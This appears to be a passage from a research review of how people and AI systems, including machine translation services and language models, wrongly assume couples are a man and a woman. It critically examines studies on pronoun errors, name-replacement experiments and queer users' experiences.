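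Land and Kitzinger (2005), in *Speaking as a Lesbian*, collected 150 phone calls from five lesbian households in England. With friends and family, the women mentioned their partners as casually as anyone else would. With strangers at companies and doctors' surgeries, they said "partner" or "spouse", and the strangers often used "he" or "husband" in response.

One of the women, Janice, rang an insurance company and asked for car insurance for "self and spouse". The salesman referred to her husband while explaining two legal questions he was about to ask. Correcting him would have meant interrupting, so she let it pass. Land and Kitzinger point out that correcting him later would show she had let the mistake stand, and he might think she had tried to hide something. Some minutes later, after she had audibly consulted a woman in the house about an old claim, the salesman went back to "spouse",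 and Janice replied with "her surname".

When Janice rang a second insurer, she told the salesman outright that her spouse was a woman. He apologised twice and assured her that married is married, but his computer would not accept two women as a married couple. The call went on for another 28 minutes while he consulted a manager, who agreed to ask head office. Janice had married in Canada, and Britain did not then recognise the marriage, so the restriction reflected the law and not just a careless default. Even so, the salesman had no way to change the program after correcting his own mistake at once.

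Another of the women, Nicola, tried to register her partner with a dentist. The receptionist asked for "his" name, and Nicola said it was Sandra Ferry. The receptionist asked for the first name again, and Nicola repeated "Sandra". The receptionist then asked whether the appointment was for him or for Nicola. She had clear evidence that the partner was a woman but looked for another explanation. The translation of "la abogada" is a similar failure, since the input makes the gender clear but the system follows the default anyway. When Nicola answered "It's for her", however, the receptionist understood, laughed and apologised.

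These recordings are good evidence that the presumption creates extra work for people, such as deciding whether to interrupt an insurance salesman to correct it, which a heterosexual caller never has to do. They are weaker evidence of distress, which Land and Kitzinger did not measure. The five women were open about their sexuality, chose which calls to record and could delete any of the recordings. None of the strangers was hostile, but the risk of hostility is part of why the decision is hard. Land and Kitzinger cite a survey in which 36% of gay, lesbian and bisexual respondents mentioned fear of physical or verbal abuse when asked what they expected from a stranger who had just learned of their sexuality.

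The risks and difficulties of correcting an assumption are different with software. A woman who types "my wife, actually" to a chatbot needn't fear violence from it, and she can interrupt it whenever she likes. But she can't correct a translation into a language she can't read.

Weber and colleagues describe a study of Twitter and Reddit which found that gender-neutral words such as "partner" and "spouse" have become steadily more common, with the sharpest rise among heterosexual, liberal and better-off users. A listener can therefore infer less about a speaker from "my partner" than in 2005. A listener who responds with "he" is guessing, and one who assumes the speaker is gay would also often be wrong.

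*I am yet to encounter any survey that actually reflects my life* reports on two focus groups about sexual health research, whose members included lesbians, bisexual women and transgender people. Participants had met heteronormative assumptions from strangers, at work, in health care and in sex education, and described them as more frequent than homophobia. They called meeting and challenging these assumptions exhausting, invalidating and frustrating. Two focus groups can't establish how typical this is, but if it is typical, the small harms of each assumption add up, and a minor translation error could matter to someone who has already corrected a receptionist and an insurance salesman that week.

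### The dispute over small slights

Psychologists have argued for years about whether microaggressions add up to serious harm. These are small, everyday remarks or acts that express a low view of a minority, often unintentionally. In 2017 Scott Lilienfeld published a long critique of research on the subject. He argued that researchers had not defined microaggressions clearly or shown that most members of minorities take them badly, that prejudice lies behind them, or that they damage mental health. He also thought that researchers relied too heavily on people's reports of their own experiences. Someone prone to negative emotions may notice more slights and also have worse mental health, so reported slights and poor mental health would be correlated even if the slights did no harm.

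Lilienfeld accepted that subtle prejudice exists and can hurt, but he wanted researchers to drop the word "microaggression" and organisations to suspend training based on it until the evidence improved. Derald Wing Sue, who had done much to popularise the idea, replied that the experience of people who live with such slights is itself evidence. Monnica Williams answered in 2020 that later studies had linked a tendency to make such remarks to measured prejudice, and receiving them to poorer mental health.

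Most of this dispute concerned race, but it carries over to pronouns fairly well. Some of Lilienfeld's objections do not apply to Stewart and Mihalcea, who define the error precisely, in a form a computer can count, and say they are not alleging malice. Land and Kitzinger also worked from recordings, so they did not rely on anyone's memory of being slighted. It is still unclear whether most people in same-gender relationships mind such errors and whether the errors do them lasting harm. Lilienfeld seems right to demand evidence on both points, and Sue's reply is a reason to begin by asking the people concerned.

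### Queer users of language systems

NLP researchers have seldom asked queer users what they think. Weber and colleagues surveyed 86 papers and found that most cited the effect on queer people as a motive, but very few involved queer people in developing or evaluating their methods. Of the 15 papers on detecting hate speech and toxicity, three involved them. Researchers more often use identity terms, pronouns and automatic scores as proxies for users' views.

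WinoQueer, a benchmark that Felkner and colleagues released in 2023, tests language models for stereotypes that queer people themselves reported as harmful. It puts these stereotypes into pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful", and checks which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. Asking the people affected is better than relying on researchers' guesses about what offends them. But the sentences are insults, and a model could favour none of them and still assume that a lawyer with a wife is a man. Queer people also contributed before the models were tested, so the benchmark shows which beliefs they find hurtful but not how they feel about anything a model wrote to them.

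Other researchers have studied queer people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, where recognising a user's partner correctly matters. Weber and colleagues summarise three such studies, including interviews by Ma and colleagues (2024). They report that the chatbots did some good and could be useful for initial support, but that their advice was generic and, outside the United States, culturally insensitive. Ma and colleagues found that the chatbots often missed the nuances of LGBTQ identity. But a chatbot can recognise that a woman has a girlfriend and still give her poor advice, such as telling her parents about the relationship without considering how they might react. General complaints about missing nuance therefore can't be counted as complaints about misread couples, and interviews would have to separate the two to show which did more harm.

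*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of queer people using generative AI. The researchers gave 13 queer artists in the United States free access to GPT-4, a language model, and DALL-E 3, an image generator, for five weeks in early 2024. The artists met in weekly online workshops, made slides about their experiences and discussed them. The researchers also logged 778 messages to GPT-4 and 2,092 attempts to generate images, so they could compare what the artists said with what they had typed.

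One artist who makes homoerotic work gave DALL-E 3 the word "intimacy" as a prompt 24 times. The moderation system refused five attempts, and none of the images he got showed a same-gender couple. He compared this to the "dull trauma of never actually seeing ourselves represented" and added, "We have to work to adjust the prompts to be seen." This is much like what Land and Kitzinger found in telephone calls, in that the default already suits other people and he has to make an extra effort to get what he wants.

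The 24 attempts are weak as a measurement. If one image in twenty showed a same-gender couple, a run of 19 without one would still occur more than a third of the time. Taylor and colleagues did not store the images, so nobody can count more of them. The artist's reaction is better evidence than his count. He described a lifetime of not seeing couples like his own, to which the images added a little, roughly as minority stress theory would predict. But this is one man's reaction to images of strangers, not to a mistake about his own relationship.

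When a different artist asked GPT-4 for queer poetry, it wrote about "hidden love" and told her that "love is not a crime". She asked for the same poem without shame, found shame in the next version too, and then asked for one without moral judgment. GPT-4 would have passed a test of recognition, because it recognised the couple at once. She complained that it treated the love as needing a defence, which nobody expects in a poem about a man and a woman. Two other artists typed "a queer person" into DALL-E 3 and got mostly stereotyped images of slim young people covered in rainbows.

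Some artists complained about refusals. GPT-4 declined to make one artist's homoerotic poems more explicit, and DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the 2,092 image prompts for various reasons. These complaints don't depend on any theory of representation, because the systems withheld something the artists had asked for. They are not evidence that defaults alone do harm, though the artists probably felt that refusals and defaults were parts of the same problem.

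Taylor and colleagues recruited through social media and their own contacts, and most of the 13 participants seemed chiefly interested in auditing the models or trying to break them. They were therefore good at finding faults, but their experience is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Several were content to use GPT-4 for cover letters, emails and computer code, which don't involve mentioning a partner. Both models are also long out of date, so the workshops are better evidence of how people react to such outputs than of what today's systems produce.

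Some queer users may not want a system to recognise them at all. Weber and colleagues discuss "critical refusal", the choice to stay out of a system's categories, for instance by leaving a gender box blank or writing in deliberately ambiguous language. A woman who writes "my partner" to a chatbot may be glad if it never works out the partner's gender. She could still resent being misdescribed, though, if the chatbot replies with "your husband" and so puts her in the wrong category.

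None of these studies measured how people are affected when their relationship is misread. Taylor and colleagues recorded what artists thought of the outputs, Felkner and colleagues collected stereotypes, and Ma and colleagues interviewed people about support. Land and Kitzinger came closest, because their recordings include real people getting women's partners wrong, but they studied what the women said next, not how they felt afterwards. The case that these errors hurt users therefore combines a plausible theory, evidence about worse forms of stigma, and a few people's accounts of being tired of such errors. This makes some harm likely for people who meet the error often and notice it, but doesn't show how large the harm is.

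An experiment could test whether stigma makes a wrong pronoun more hurtful. People in same-gender and different-gender relationships would write a few sentences about their own partner, rather than rate invented ones. Researchers would then show half of each group an accurate translation and the other half one with the wrong pronoun and an explanation of the mistake. Questionnaires like those Chien and Danks list would detect any immediate effect. Since everyone dislikes being misquoted, only a larger effect on people in same-gender relationships would suggest that stigma makes the error hurt more.

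## Controlled tests of machine translation

A system's mistakes about couples are easiest to count in translation. A sentence in Spanish, French or Italian can make both partners' genders clear, yet the system must still infer the English pronoun. Stewart and Mihalcea based their test on sentences like these.

### How the pronoun goes wrong

In the Spanish sentence "la abogada besó a su esposa", only the subject noun shows that the English pronoun should be "her", because "su" can mean "his" or "her". French and Italian possessives match the partner's gender, so "sa femme" and "sua moglie" can mean "his wife" or "her wife", and "son mari" and "suo marito" can mean "his husband" or "her husband".

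In all three languages, the translator has to look back past the verb to the subject to choose the pronoun.

A system could fill in the pronoun by several rules, and each would leave its own pattern of right and wrong answers.

| Rule for choosing the pronoun | Woman with a wife | Man with a husband | Woman with a husband | Man with a wife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the subject noun | Right | Right | Right | Right |
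| Always write "his" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Write "his" before "wife" and "her" before "husband" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Copy the gender of the French or Italian possessive | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Most research on gender in machine translation looks for something like the second rule, a default to the masculine. Only sentences about same-gender couples can reveal the third rule, which is the heteronormative one.

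### The experiment

Stewart and Mihalcea generated their sentences from five templates, in which somebody meets a partner on a date, kisses them, marries them, lives with them or has a child with them. The subject was one of 50 occupations, such as "analyst" or "writer", each in a masculine and a feminine form. The partner was a boyfriend, girlfriend, husband, wife, fiancé or fiancée. These combinations make 3,000 sentences per language, half of them about same-gender couples, or fewer where the researchers dropped nouns whose form did not show the person's gender.

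They ran the sentences through three services that developers can build into their own products: Google Cloud Translation, Amazon Translate and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator. They counted a translation as correct if the English possessive matched the gender of the subject noun, so they checked only the pronoun. If a service had turned "la abogada besó a su esposa" into "the lawyer kissed her husband", that would have counted as correct, even though it changed two women into a man and a woman. The scores could therefore overstate how many same-gender couples the services preserved.

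Amazon's service was the most accurate, at 51% for same-gender couples and 100% for different-gender couples. Google's was less accurate on same-gender couples, and Microsoft's was worse still. Accuracy on same-gender couples was highest for translations from Spanish, followed by French and then Italian. The researchers suggest that the services had learned from different mixtures of text in each language, but could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

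The study used McNemar's test to check whether the gap in errors between same-gender and different-gender sentences could be due to chance. The test is meant for matched pairs, such as "la abogada besó a su esposa" and "la abogada besó a su esposo". It uses only the pairs in which exactly one translation is wrong, and checks whether those errors are split evenly between the two kinds of sentence. Amazon's service made no errors on different-gender couples, so in all of these pairs the error was in the same-gender sentence. With up to 4,500 same-gender sentences across the three languages, there could be about 2,200 such pairs, so the gap was clearly not due to chance.

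The test does not show that the same gap would appear in ordinary writing. Its sentences are close copies of one another, so 3,000 of them vary much less than 3,000 sentences from novels and letters would.

### A shortcut that fits the scores

Of the four rules in the table, only a mixture of the first and third fits Amazon's scores. Guessing could produce an accuracy of 51%, but a service that guessed would also get about half of the different-gender sentences wrong, and Amazon's got none of them wrong. A service that always wrote "his" would fail whenever a woman had a husband. The fourth rule, copying the French or Italian possessive, would do well on the sentences that the services most often got wrong.

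Suppose that a system uses the shortcut, writing "his" before "wife" and "her" before "husband", in a share *s* of sentences, and reads the subject noun in the rest. On different-gender sentences both methods give the right pronoun, so accuracy is

*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 1 = 1.

On same-gender sentences the shortcut always fails and reading the noun always works, so accuracy is

*s* × 0 + (1 − *s*) × 1 = 1 − *s*.

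A same-gender score of 51% then implies that *s* is about 0.49, meaning that Amazon's service behaved as though it ignored the subject's gender in about half of the sentences. The different-gender score cannot be used to detect this, because it would be 100% for any value of *s*.

The model describes the services' outputs, not their inner workings, and it is too simple. A neural translation system probably doesn't switch between two rules but weighs all the clues in each sentence. When a woman has a husband, the subject noun and the partner word both favour "her", so the pronoun is correct whichever clue counts for more. When she has a wife, the clues conflict, and the stronger one determines the pronoun. Like the two-rule model, this version gives scores near 100% for different-gender couples, but it also predicts that accuracy on same-gender couples should be lowest for the partner words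 that English ties most closely to one pronoun.

Weber and colleagues report a likely reason for such ties. Combinations such as "her wife" are rare in training data, and researchers have found that this rarity impairs translation. The dispute over bias and ordinary error is partly about whether it is reasonable for a system to rely on the more common combination.

### Partner words and occupations

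Stewart and Mihalcea ran a logistic regression to find out which same-gender sentences the services got right. This method estimates how much each feature of a sentence changes the odds of a correct pronoun while the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a feature's coefficient gives its odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. The coefficient for "husband" or "wife" was −2.98, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.05.

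| Feature of the sentence | Compared with | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Husband" or "wife" | "Fiancé" or "fiancée" | −2.98 | 0.05 |
| "Boyfriend" or "girlfriend" | "Fiancé" or "fiancée" | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| Microsoft | Amazon | −1.53 | 0.22 |
| Google | Amazon | −0.71 | 0.49 |
| Male subject | Female subject | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Italian | French | −0.53 | 0.59 |
| Spanish | French | +0.52 | 1.67 |
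| Female share of the occupation | One standard deviation lower | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| Income of the occupation | One standard deviation lower | −0.19 | 0.83 |
| Median age in the occupation | One standard deviation lower | −0.12 | 0.88 |

The word for the partner matters far more than anything else. For a French sentence about a woman in an average occupation, the regression predicts that Amazon's service will choose the right pronoun 79% of the time if her partner is her fiancée, 71% if she is her girlfriend and 16% if she is her wife. In the shortcut model, changing "fiancée" to "wife" raises *s* from 0.21 to 0.84. The overall figure of 51% averages sentences that the service usually got right with sentences that it usually got wrong.

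The occupation's effect is small by comparison. Raising its income by one standard deviation lowers the prediction for the woman with a fiancée from 79% to 75%. Even switching from an occupation two standard deviations below average on income, female share and age to one two standard deviations above average on all three would have less effect than changing "fiancée" to "wife".

But the paper's discussion is mostly about the occupations. Stewart and Mihalcea suggest that the services may have learned to associate socially conservative norms with well-paid occupations, such as dentist and lawyer, and with occupations whose workers tend to be older, such as farmer and judge. They also suggest that the training text often described people in occupations with many women as part of traditional couples, as in "the teacher and her husband".

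The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results. They had expected better accuracy for occupations with higher incomes, more women and younger workers, but only the prediction about age was correct. The regression also treats its 11,070 translations as independent, though an occupation's income is the same in every sentence about it. The total implies 123 combinations of occupation and language, or about 41 occupations in each of the three languages. Under a rough standard correction, a correlation of only about 0.04 between results for the same occupation would make the income effect statistically insignificant. The effect of "wife" and "husband" is much less vulnerable to this problem, because every occupation appeared with all the partner words.

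Occupational stereotypes could also explain part of the result for female share. English-speaking writers more often call a nurse "she", so for a male nurse with a husband, both the occupation and the husband make a system more likely to write "her". For a female nurse with a wife, the stereotype would favour the correct pronoun. The regression uses the same female-share coefficient for both couples, so it can't separate these opposite effects. Letting that coefficient differ between male and female subjects could separate them.

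The services translated about 15% of the same-gender sentences correctly for "judge" and about two-thirds for "athlete", the most striking contrast between occupations. Stewart and Mihalcea connect this with athletes being more in the public eye, but the comparison is weak evidence of an effect of fame. French "l'athlète" and Italian "l'atleta" have the same form for a man and a woman, as does "l'analyste", which the researchers dropped from the French sentences for that reason. If they applied the rule consistently, the score for "athlete" comes from Spanish alone, the language with the best results, while "judge" shows its gender through the article in all three languages. If they didn't, many of the sentences about athletes had no single right answer.

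The partner words suggest a simpler explanation, though it too was formed after seeing the results. "Wife" and "husband" are strong clues to the pronoun because most couples in English text are a man and a woman. "Fiancé" and "fiancée" sound alike and English writers often confuse the spellings, so a system learns less from them about which pronoun to expect. "Girlfriend" falls in between, perhaps because women also use it for their female friends, which makes "her girlfriend" an ordinary phrase. One could test this explanation by counting how often each pronoun precedes each word in a large body of English and checking whether the counts predict the errors.

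If that is right, the services could have failed without learning any bias about judges or dentists. They were most likely to fail on the words for married couples, which a woman would also use in a visa application.

The regression is also evidence against a general masculine default as the cause. Such a default would have produced better translations for sentences about two men than for sentences about two women, because "his husband" would be right. The translations for two men were instead worse, with an odds ratio of 0.57.

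### What the sentences leave out

The test sentences are artificial, and each stands alone. Weber and colleagues consider such templates good for exposing gross biases but unrepresentative of how people write. A real biography might name the lawyer, call her "ella" ("she") in the next sentence and describe her wedding. Those clues could help a service that uses the surrounding text, but not one that translates each sentence separately. The error rate for whole documents could be lower than the one Stewart and Mihalcea found, but their data do not show by how much.

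The experiment covers three related languages and only one direction of translation. Translating the other way, from English, poses a different problem. In "the lawyer kissed her wife", the pronoun shows that the lawyer is a woman, so the Spanish noun should be feminine, "la abogada". A system that wrote "el abogado" could be following the masculine default for lawyers, the different-gender default for people with wives, or both. The two defaults would conflict in "the lawyer kissed his husband", so a tester would need both female and male couples to distinguish them.

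Stewart and Mihalcea took incomes, ages and the share of women in each occupation from US statistics. They assume that occupations rank in much the same order in French-, Italian- and Spanish-speaking countries, which is plausible for doctors and nurses but untested. This assumption affects only the three occupation coefficients, not the gap between same-gender and different-gender couples.

The study also left out gender-neutral language, and a test that includes it suggests that non-binary people fare worse. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested large language models translating from English into French, using masculine, feminine and gender-inclusive versions of each sentence. The models did worst on the inclusive versions. More informative prompts raised the scores for inclusive language but tended to lower them for the other two.

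### Couples in Icelandic

In one test, systems translating from English into Icelandic had to choose a plural pronoun. Icelandic has three words for "they": "þær" for women, "þeir" for men and "þau" for a mixed group. In "These women are my neighbors. They have two children", the correct pronoun is "þær". A system that writes "þau" has presumably taken the parents to be a man and a woman.

*The GenderQueer Test Suite* (Friðriksdóttir, 2024) used such passages to look for heteronormativity in the 17 systems that entered an English–Icelandic translation competition that year. In other passages, the neighbours had dogs, cats, parrots or goldfish instead of children. If the systems assumed that parents are a man and a woman, they should have written "þau" more often when the passage mentioned children.

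The results were mixed. Among the lighter systems, the preference for "þau" was stronger in passages without children, the reverse of the prediction. Friðriksdóttir nevertheless thinks the hypothesis largely holds, because systems that struggled with mixed couples generally translated the passages about children more accurately. This is weak support, because the passages without children were fewer and a difference in accuracy doesn't show which wrong pronoun a system chose. Only "þau" would turn two mothers into a man and a woman. A system that called them "þeir" was probably following the Icelandic custom of using the masculine for people in general, and one system used the masculine every time.

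The passages are also less clearly about couples than the sentences about wives are. Two women who live next door and have two children may be partners, but they could also be sisters with one child each. Some passages describe the women as lesbians, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that they are a couple.

The types of system differed much more clearly. Most systems based on large language models almost always matched the pronoun to the people in the first sentence. The lighter systems rarely got more than 60% right and almost never used the feminine. The better systems could therefore carry a stated gender from one sentence to the next, including for two women with children. All 17 systems did badly when "they" meant one person, and the best, GPT-4, scored 40.5%.

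### Large language models as translators

Stewart and Mihalcea's scores describe translation services as they were in about 2023, and the three companies may have changed or replaced them since. Many people now translate with large language models, which are trained on far more text and can follow instructions about gender. Newer tests of these models mostly examine the gender of one person at a time, so they give only indirect evidence about couples.

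Some of the evidence favours the newer systems. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) used 288 German sentences about people in various occupations to compare a large language model with five established translation services, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. The language model did best, though most systems still showed bias. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) compared how well systems translated masculine and feminine versions of sentences into Basque. Systems translating from Spanish generally did better on the masculine versions, but most differences were small and not statistically significant.

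The masculine default has lasted longer when the input leaves gender open. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) had translation systems and language models translate gender-ambiguous English sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. The systems still defaulted to men, with exceptions mainly in Dutch. Asking for alternatives produced more varied translations.

*ProText* (Bowler and Yang, 2026) provides the closest recent finding about couples, though it tested two language models on rewriting tasks, such as summarising a passage or changing its style, rather than on translation. The models were especially prone to assign the wrong gender when the text had no explicit clue to it, or when they fell back on heteronormative assumptions. Such defaults therefore still affected some language models in 2026, but it doesn't follow that the same models would mistranslate "la abogada besó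 a su esposa", where the clue is explicit.

Repeating the 2023 experiment on current models would take little work, since the sentences are short and a program can score them. A model that uses the subject noun should do as well with "wife" as with "fiancée", and as well with two women as with a woman and a man. If a model scored 95% overall but nearly all its errors involved wives and husbands, it would still be using the shortcut, with a smaller *s*.

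### Languages without gendered pronouns

Finnish, Turkish and Hungarian have no separate words for "he" and "she". The Finnish sentence "hän suuteli vaimoaan" means that somebody kissed their wife, without specifying whether that person is a man or a woman. Both "he kissed his wife" and "she kissed her wife" are faithful translations, so a researcher can only count how often a system picks each one. "Hän suuteli puolisoaan" also leaves the spouse's gender unspecified, because "puoliso" can mean husband or wife.

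Turkish can leave out the pronoun. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018) gives the example "Biliyor mu?", which can mean either "Does she know?" or "Does he know?". Google estimated that about one in ten Turkish queries was ambiguous in this way.

*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from six languages whose pronouns don't mark gender, including Finnish and Turkish. In some of its 3,950 items, a clue settled the pronoun. In one Indonesian example, Isabella loves sport, Ali loves music, and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, so the right pronoun is "she". GPT-4 used the right pronoun in 89% of these items and Google Translate in 55%. When nothing settled the gender, both systems used masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones, and four to six times as often in sentences about leadership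 and professional success.

GPT-4's 89% is mildly encouraging for couples. The item about Isabella contains no familiar phrase that, like "his wife", makes the wrong answer more likely. The items also typically pair a man with a woman, as in "king and queen" or "bride and groom", so the dataset could not show whether a system misreads two brides. The overall scores, including GPT-4's average of 36% across all items, are harsh because Zahraei and Emami wanted the English word "one" when the gender was open, as in "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write.

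Another approach is to list every translation that the source allows. *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) collected between 1,250 and 1,850 sentences from each of Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. Linguists marked each person whose gender appeared only in the English translation and wrote feminine, masculine and, where possible, neutral versions, keeping any gender that the source specified. By this method, the Finnish "hän suuteli vaimoaan" would become "she kissed her wife", "he kissed his wife" and "they kissed their wife".

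Rarrick and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to produce such versions from an existing translation. When pronouns were the only gendered words and everyone in the original translation had the same gender, between 96% and 99% of its versions matched the linguists' exactly. For sentences with gendered nouns such as "sister", which include sentences about wives and husbands, the figure was mostly between 50% and 80%. Some of the mismatches were harmless, such as "Ms." where the linguists had "Mrs.". But when a linguist checked the Turkish sentences with gendered nouns by hand, the most common mistake was failing to change a noun that should have changed.

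The rewriting tool also gave everyone whose gender was open the same gender. From "hän suuteli puolisoaan", it would ideally produce "she kissed her wife", "he kissed his husband" and "they kissed their spouse", none of which specifies a different-gender couple. For sentences with two people whose gender was open, the linguists' own versions included the mixed combinations too.

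## Controlled tests of how language models read relationships

Translation tests show whether a system preserves a couple that a text describes. Researchers can test whether a language model recognises a couple by giving it an English text and asking how the people in it are related. Sancheti and colleagues did this with film dialogues, changing only the speakers' names.

### The name-replacement experiment

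The dialogues come from DDRel, a dataset of conversations from film scripts in which every pair of speakers has one of 13 relationship labels. Sancheti and colleagues counted "lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" as romantic and the other ten, such as "friends", "siblings" and "opponents", as non-romantic. They started with 327 conversations between a man and a woman and, to test gender pairings, kept the 271 with no explicit clue to either speaker's gender.

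The researchers used US records to compile a list of first names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Each list had 30 names, except the Hispanic one, which was shorter. They sorted the names into ten bins by the share of bearers registered as female at birth. The White list runs from Zoltan (0%) through Hayden (22.5%) and Campbell (53.9%) to Margarete (100%). They paired every name with every other name on its list, in both roles, so 30 names gave 870 pairs, and put each pair into all 271 dialogues.

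Three open models from 2023, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, then had to pick one of the 13 labels for each conversation. Only the names changed between versions of a conversation, so a model that ignored the names would give the same answer for Jack and Margarete as for Jack and Zoltan.

Llama2-7B's recall, the share of romantic dialogues that it identified as romantic, was highest when one name was a man's and the other a woman's, lower for two women's names, and lowest for two men's. Its precision, the share of its "romantic" answers that were correct, stayed between 0.78 and 0.84. The other two models showed similar trends.

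### Why steady precision points to a higher threshold

Suppose a model scores how romantic each dialogue seems and answers "romantic" when the score passes a threshold. Its recall for dialogues between two men could fall for two reasons. The model might be worse at telling which of these dialogues are romantic, and so miss more romances while mistaking other conversations for romance just as often. Or it might apply a higher threshold to them, and so miss more romances but raise fewer false alarms.

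Precision helps to tell these apart. The scores that Sancheti and colleagues report imply that 212 of the 271 dialogues were romantic and 59 were not. Say, with invented numbers, that a model finds 153 of the 212 romances when the names are a man's and a woman's, and raises 38 false alarms. Its precision is

153 / (153 + 38) = 0.80.

With two men's names, the model finds only 114. If it still raised 38 false alarms, its precision would drop to 114 / 152 = 0.75, lower than any value Sancheti and colleagues observed for Llama2-7B. If the false alarms fell in the same proportion, to 28, precision would stay at 0.80. The steady precision therefore suggests that two men have to say something more obviously romantic than a man and a woman do before the model calls them a couple.

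Since 212 of the 271 dialogues were romantic, a rule that always answered "romantic" would have a precision of 0.78, the bottom of the observed range. The model's precision therefore does not suggest that it was good at recognising romance, and Sancheti and colleagues give it too much credit when they write that it makes precise romantic predictions for all pairings.

### The same dialogues without names

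As a baseline, the researchers replaced the two names with "X" and "Y". Their published scores are enough to work out how many dialogues each model labelled romantic.

| Model | Romantic dialogues called romantic (of 212) | Other dialogues called romantic (of 59) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 146 (69%) | 37 (63%) | 61% |
| Llama2-13B | 64 (30%) | 10 (17%) | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 43 (20%) | 9 (15%) | 34% |

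Llama2-7B labelled most dialogues romantic whether or not they were. The other two models missed most of the romantic dialogues, even without names that could mislead them. A lender that used Llama2-13B to find couples for the home-loan offer that Sancheti and colleagues imagine would overlook about 70% of them, even before any effect of gender. All three models were less accurate than always answering "romantic", which would have been right 78% of the time.

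The baseline confirms that names influenced Llama2-7B, because several kinds of name pair moved its recall well away from 69% while the words stayed the same. It also makes the result harder to apply to better models. Llama2-7B inferred so little from the words of a conversation that names could easily change its answers. A model that follows the conversation well might rely very little on names, or might still use them when the words are ambiguous.

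### Two women and two men

The model did better on two women than on two men, though it should have done equally badly on both if it simply expected a couple to be a man and a woman. To find out why, Sancheti and colleagues ran a further test in which one speaker had a name and the other was "X".

In Llama2-7B, recall was 0.64 with a White man's name and 0.69 with a White woman's name, which was also the recall with no names. Recall was higher with women's names than with men's in all four groups, by five to eight points when the name matched the original speaker's gender and by two to six when it did not. In the other two models, recall was at most four points higher with women's names, and in a few comparisons it was slightly higher with men's.

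Sancheti and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may associate women with romance in general, since films often include women only as love interests. Or it may in effect average over the possible genders of "X", and a man's name scores badly because "X" might be another man.

An association between women and romance can't fully explain the results, because two women would then have scored highest. A man and a woman scored higher, so the model must also have been responding to the difference in gender. A pair of men has neither a woman nor a difference in gender, which would explain why two men scored lowest. Stewart and Mihalcea also found slightly lower accuracy for two men in translation, but they suggest that feminine job titles may be less ambiguous than masculine ones, and this explanation cannot apply to names in an English dialogue.

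### Names that carry no gender for the model

Sancheti and colleagues also tested different racial pairings, using all 327 dialogues and 80 names that clearly indicate both race and gender in US records. They kept each speaker's original gender, so every pair was a man and a woman. Llama2-7B's recall was lower for any pair with an Asian name, and lowest, at 0.68, when both names were Asian. Among the other groups, recall was about the same for interracial and same-race couples, so there was no strong evidence of bias against interracial couples.

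The researchers suspected that the model could not distinguish men's Asian names from women's. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the words around it. The researchers collected 209,800 embeddings of the names from 30 dialogues and trained a simple classifier to predict a name's gender from them. They trained it on 70% of the names in a group and tested it on the rest.

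| Names | Accuracy in predicting gender | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner gender |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Black | 96.4% | 54.2% |
| Hispanic | 80.5% | 54.2% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 54.2% |

For Asian names, the classifier did no better than guessing. If the model treats a contrast in gender as a sign of romance, it would miss that sign in "Thuy" and "Tuan" and call fewer of these couples romantic, even though they are a man and a woman. The baseline, which used "X" and "Y" as names in the same 327 dialogues, fits this explanation. Its recall was 0.71, close to the 0.68 for two Asian names, so the Asian names affected the model almost as placeholders did.

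With 20 names per group, each round of the classifier's test covered only about six names, and its accuracy on the Asian ones varied by nearly 13 points between rounds. Also, nearly all the Asian names were Vietnamese, written without Vietnamese accents, so the result may not hold for Japanese or Indian names. Adding "Ms" and "Mr" to the names would directly test whether missing gender information is the cause. If it is, recall for Asian couples should rise to the level of the others.

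This finding makes the heteronormative explanation more convincing. It suggests that the model is more likely to recognise two people as a couple when it can identify them as a man and a woman. The model would therefore also be less likely to recognise couples when it can't infer someone's gender from their name, whatever the gender of their partner.

### Dialogues written for a man and a woman

DDRel's test set contains no romance between two men or two women, so the researchers created every same-gender couple in the experiment by renaming characters written as a man and a woman. Screenwriters may give women and men different kinds of lines, and a model might fail to classify a dialogue as romantic because a man's name is attached to lines written for a woman.

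To check whether the problem was lines that didn't suit a speaker's new gender, Sancheti and colleagues gave the woman a man's name and the man a woman's name. Recall was about the same as when both speakers kept their original gender. This is quite a strong check, because a swap gives both speakers lines written for the other gender, while turning the couple into two men or two women does so for only one of them. If unsuitable lines were the problem, recall should have been lowest for the swapped couples.

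But a swapped couple is still a man and a woman, so the check can't detect lines that fit only different-gender couples. The line "we weren't even trying for a baby" suits a man and a woman whichever of them says it. Two men who are a couple could also say it, but a model might reasonably look for another reading. Pronouns can also be a clue. In the researchers' example, someone asks a woman, "You do love him, don't you?" The question is about a third person, but it hints at her sexual orientation, and the hint changes when she is given a man's name.

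Sancheti and colleagues acknowledge that real same-gender couples may also talk differently from renamed film characters, so their result applies to same-gender couples who talk like the different-gender couples in films. Recall might be higher if two women in a script discuss coming out to their parents, and lower if they are careful about what they say. The prompt may also have favoured different-gender couples, because the researchers chose the wording that gave the best accuracy on the original dialogues.

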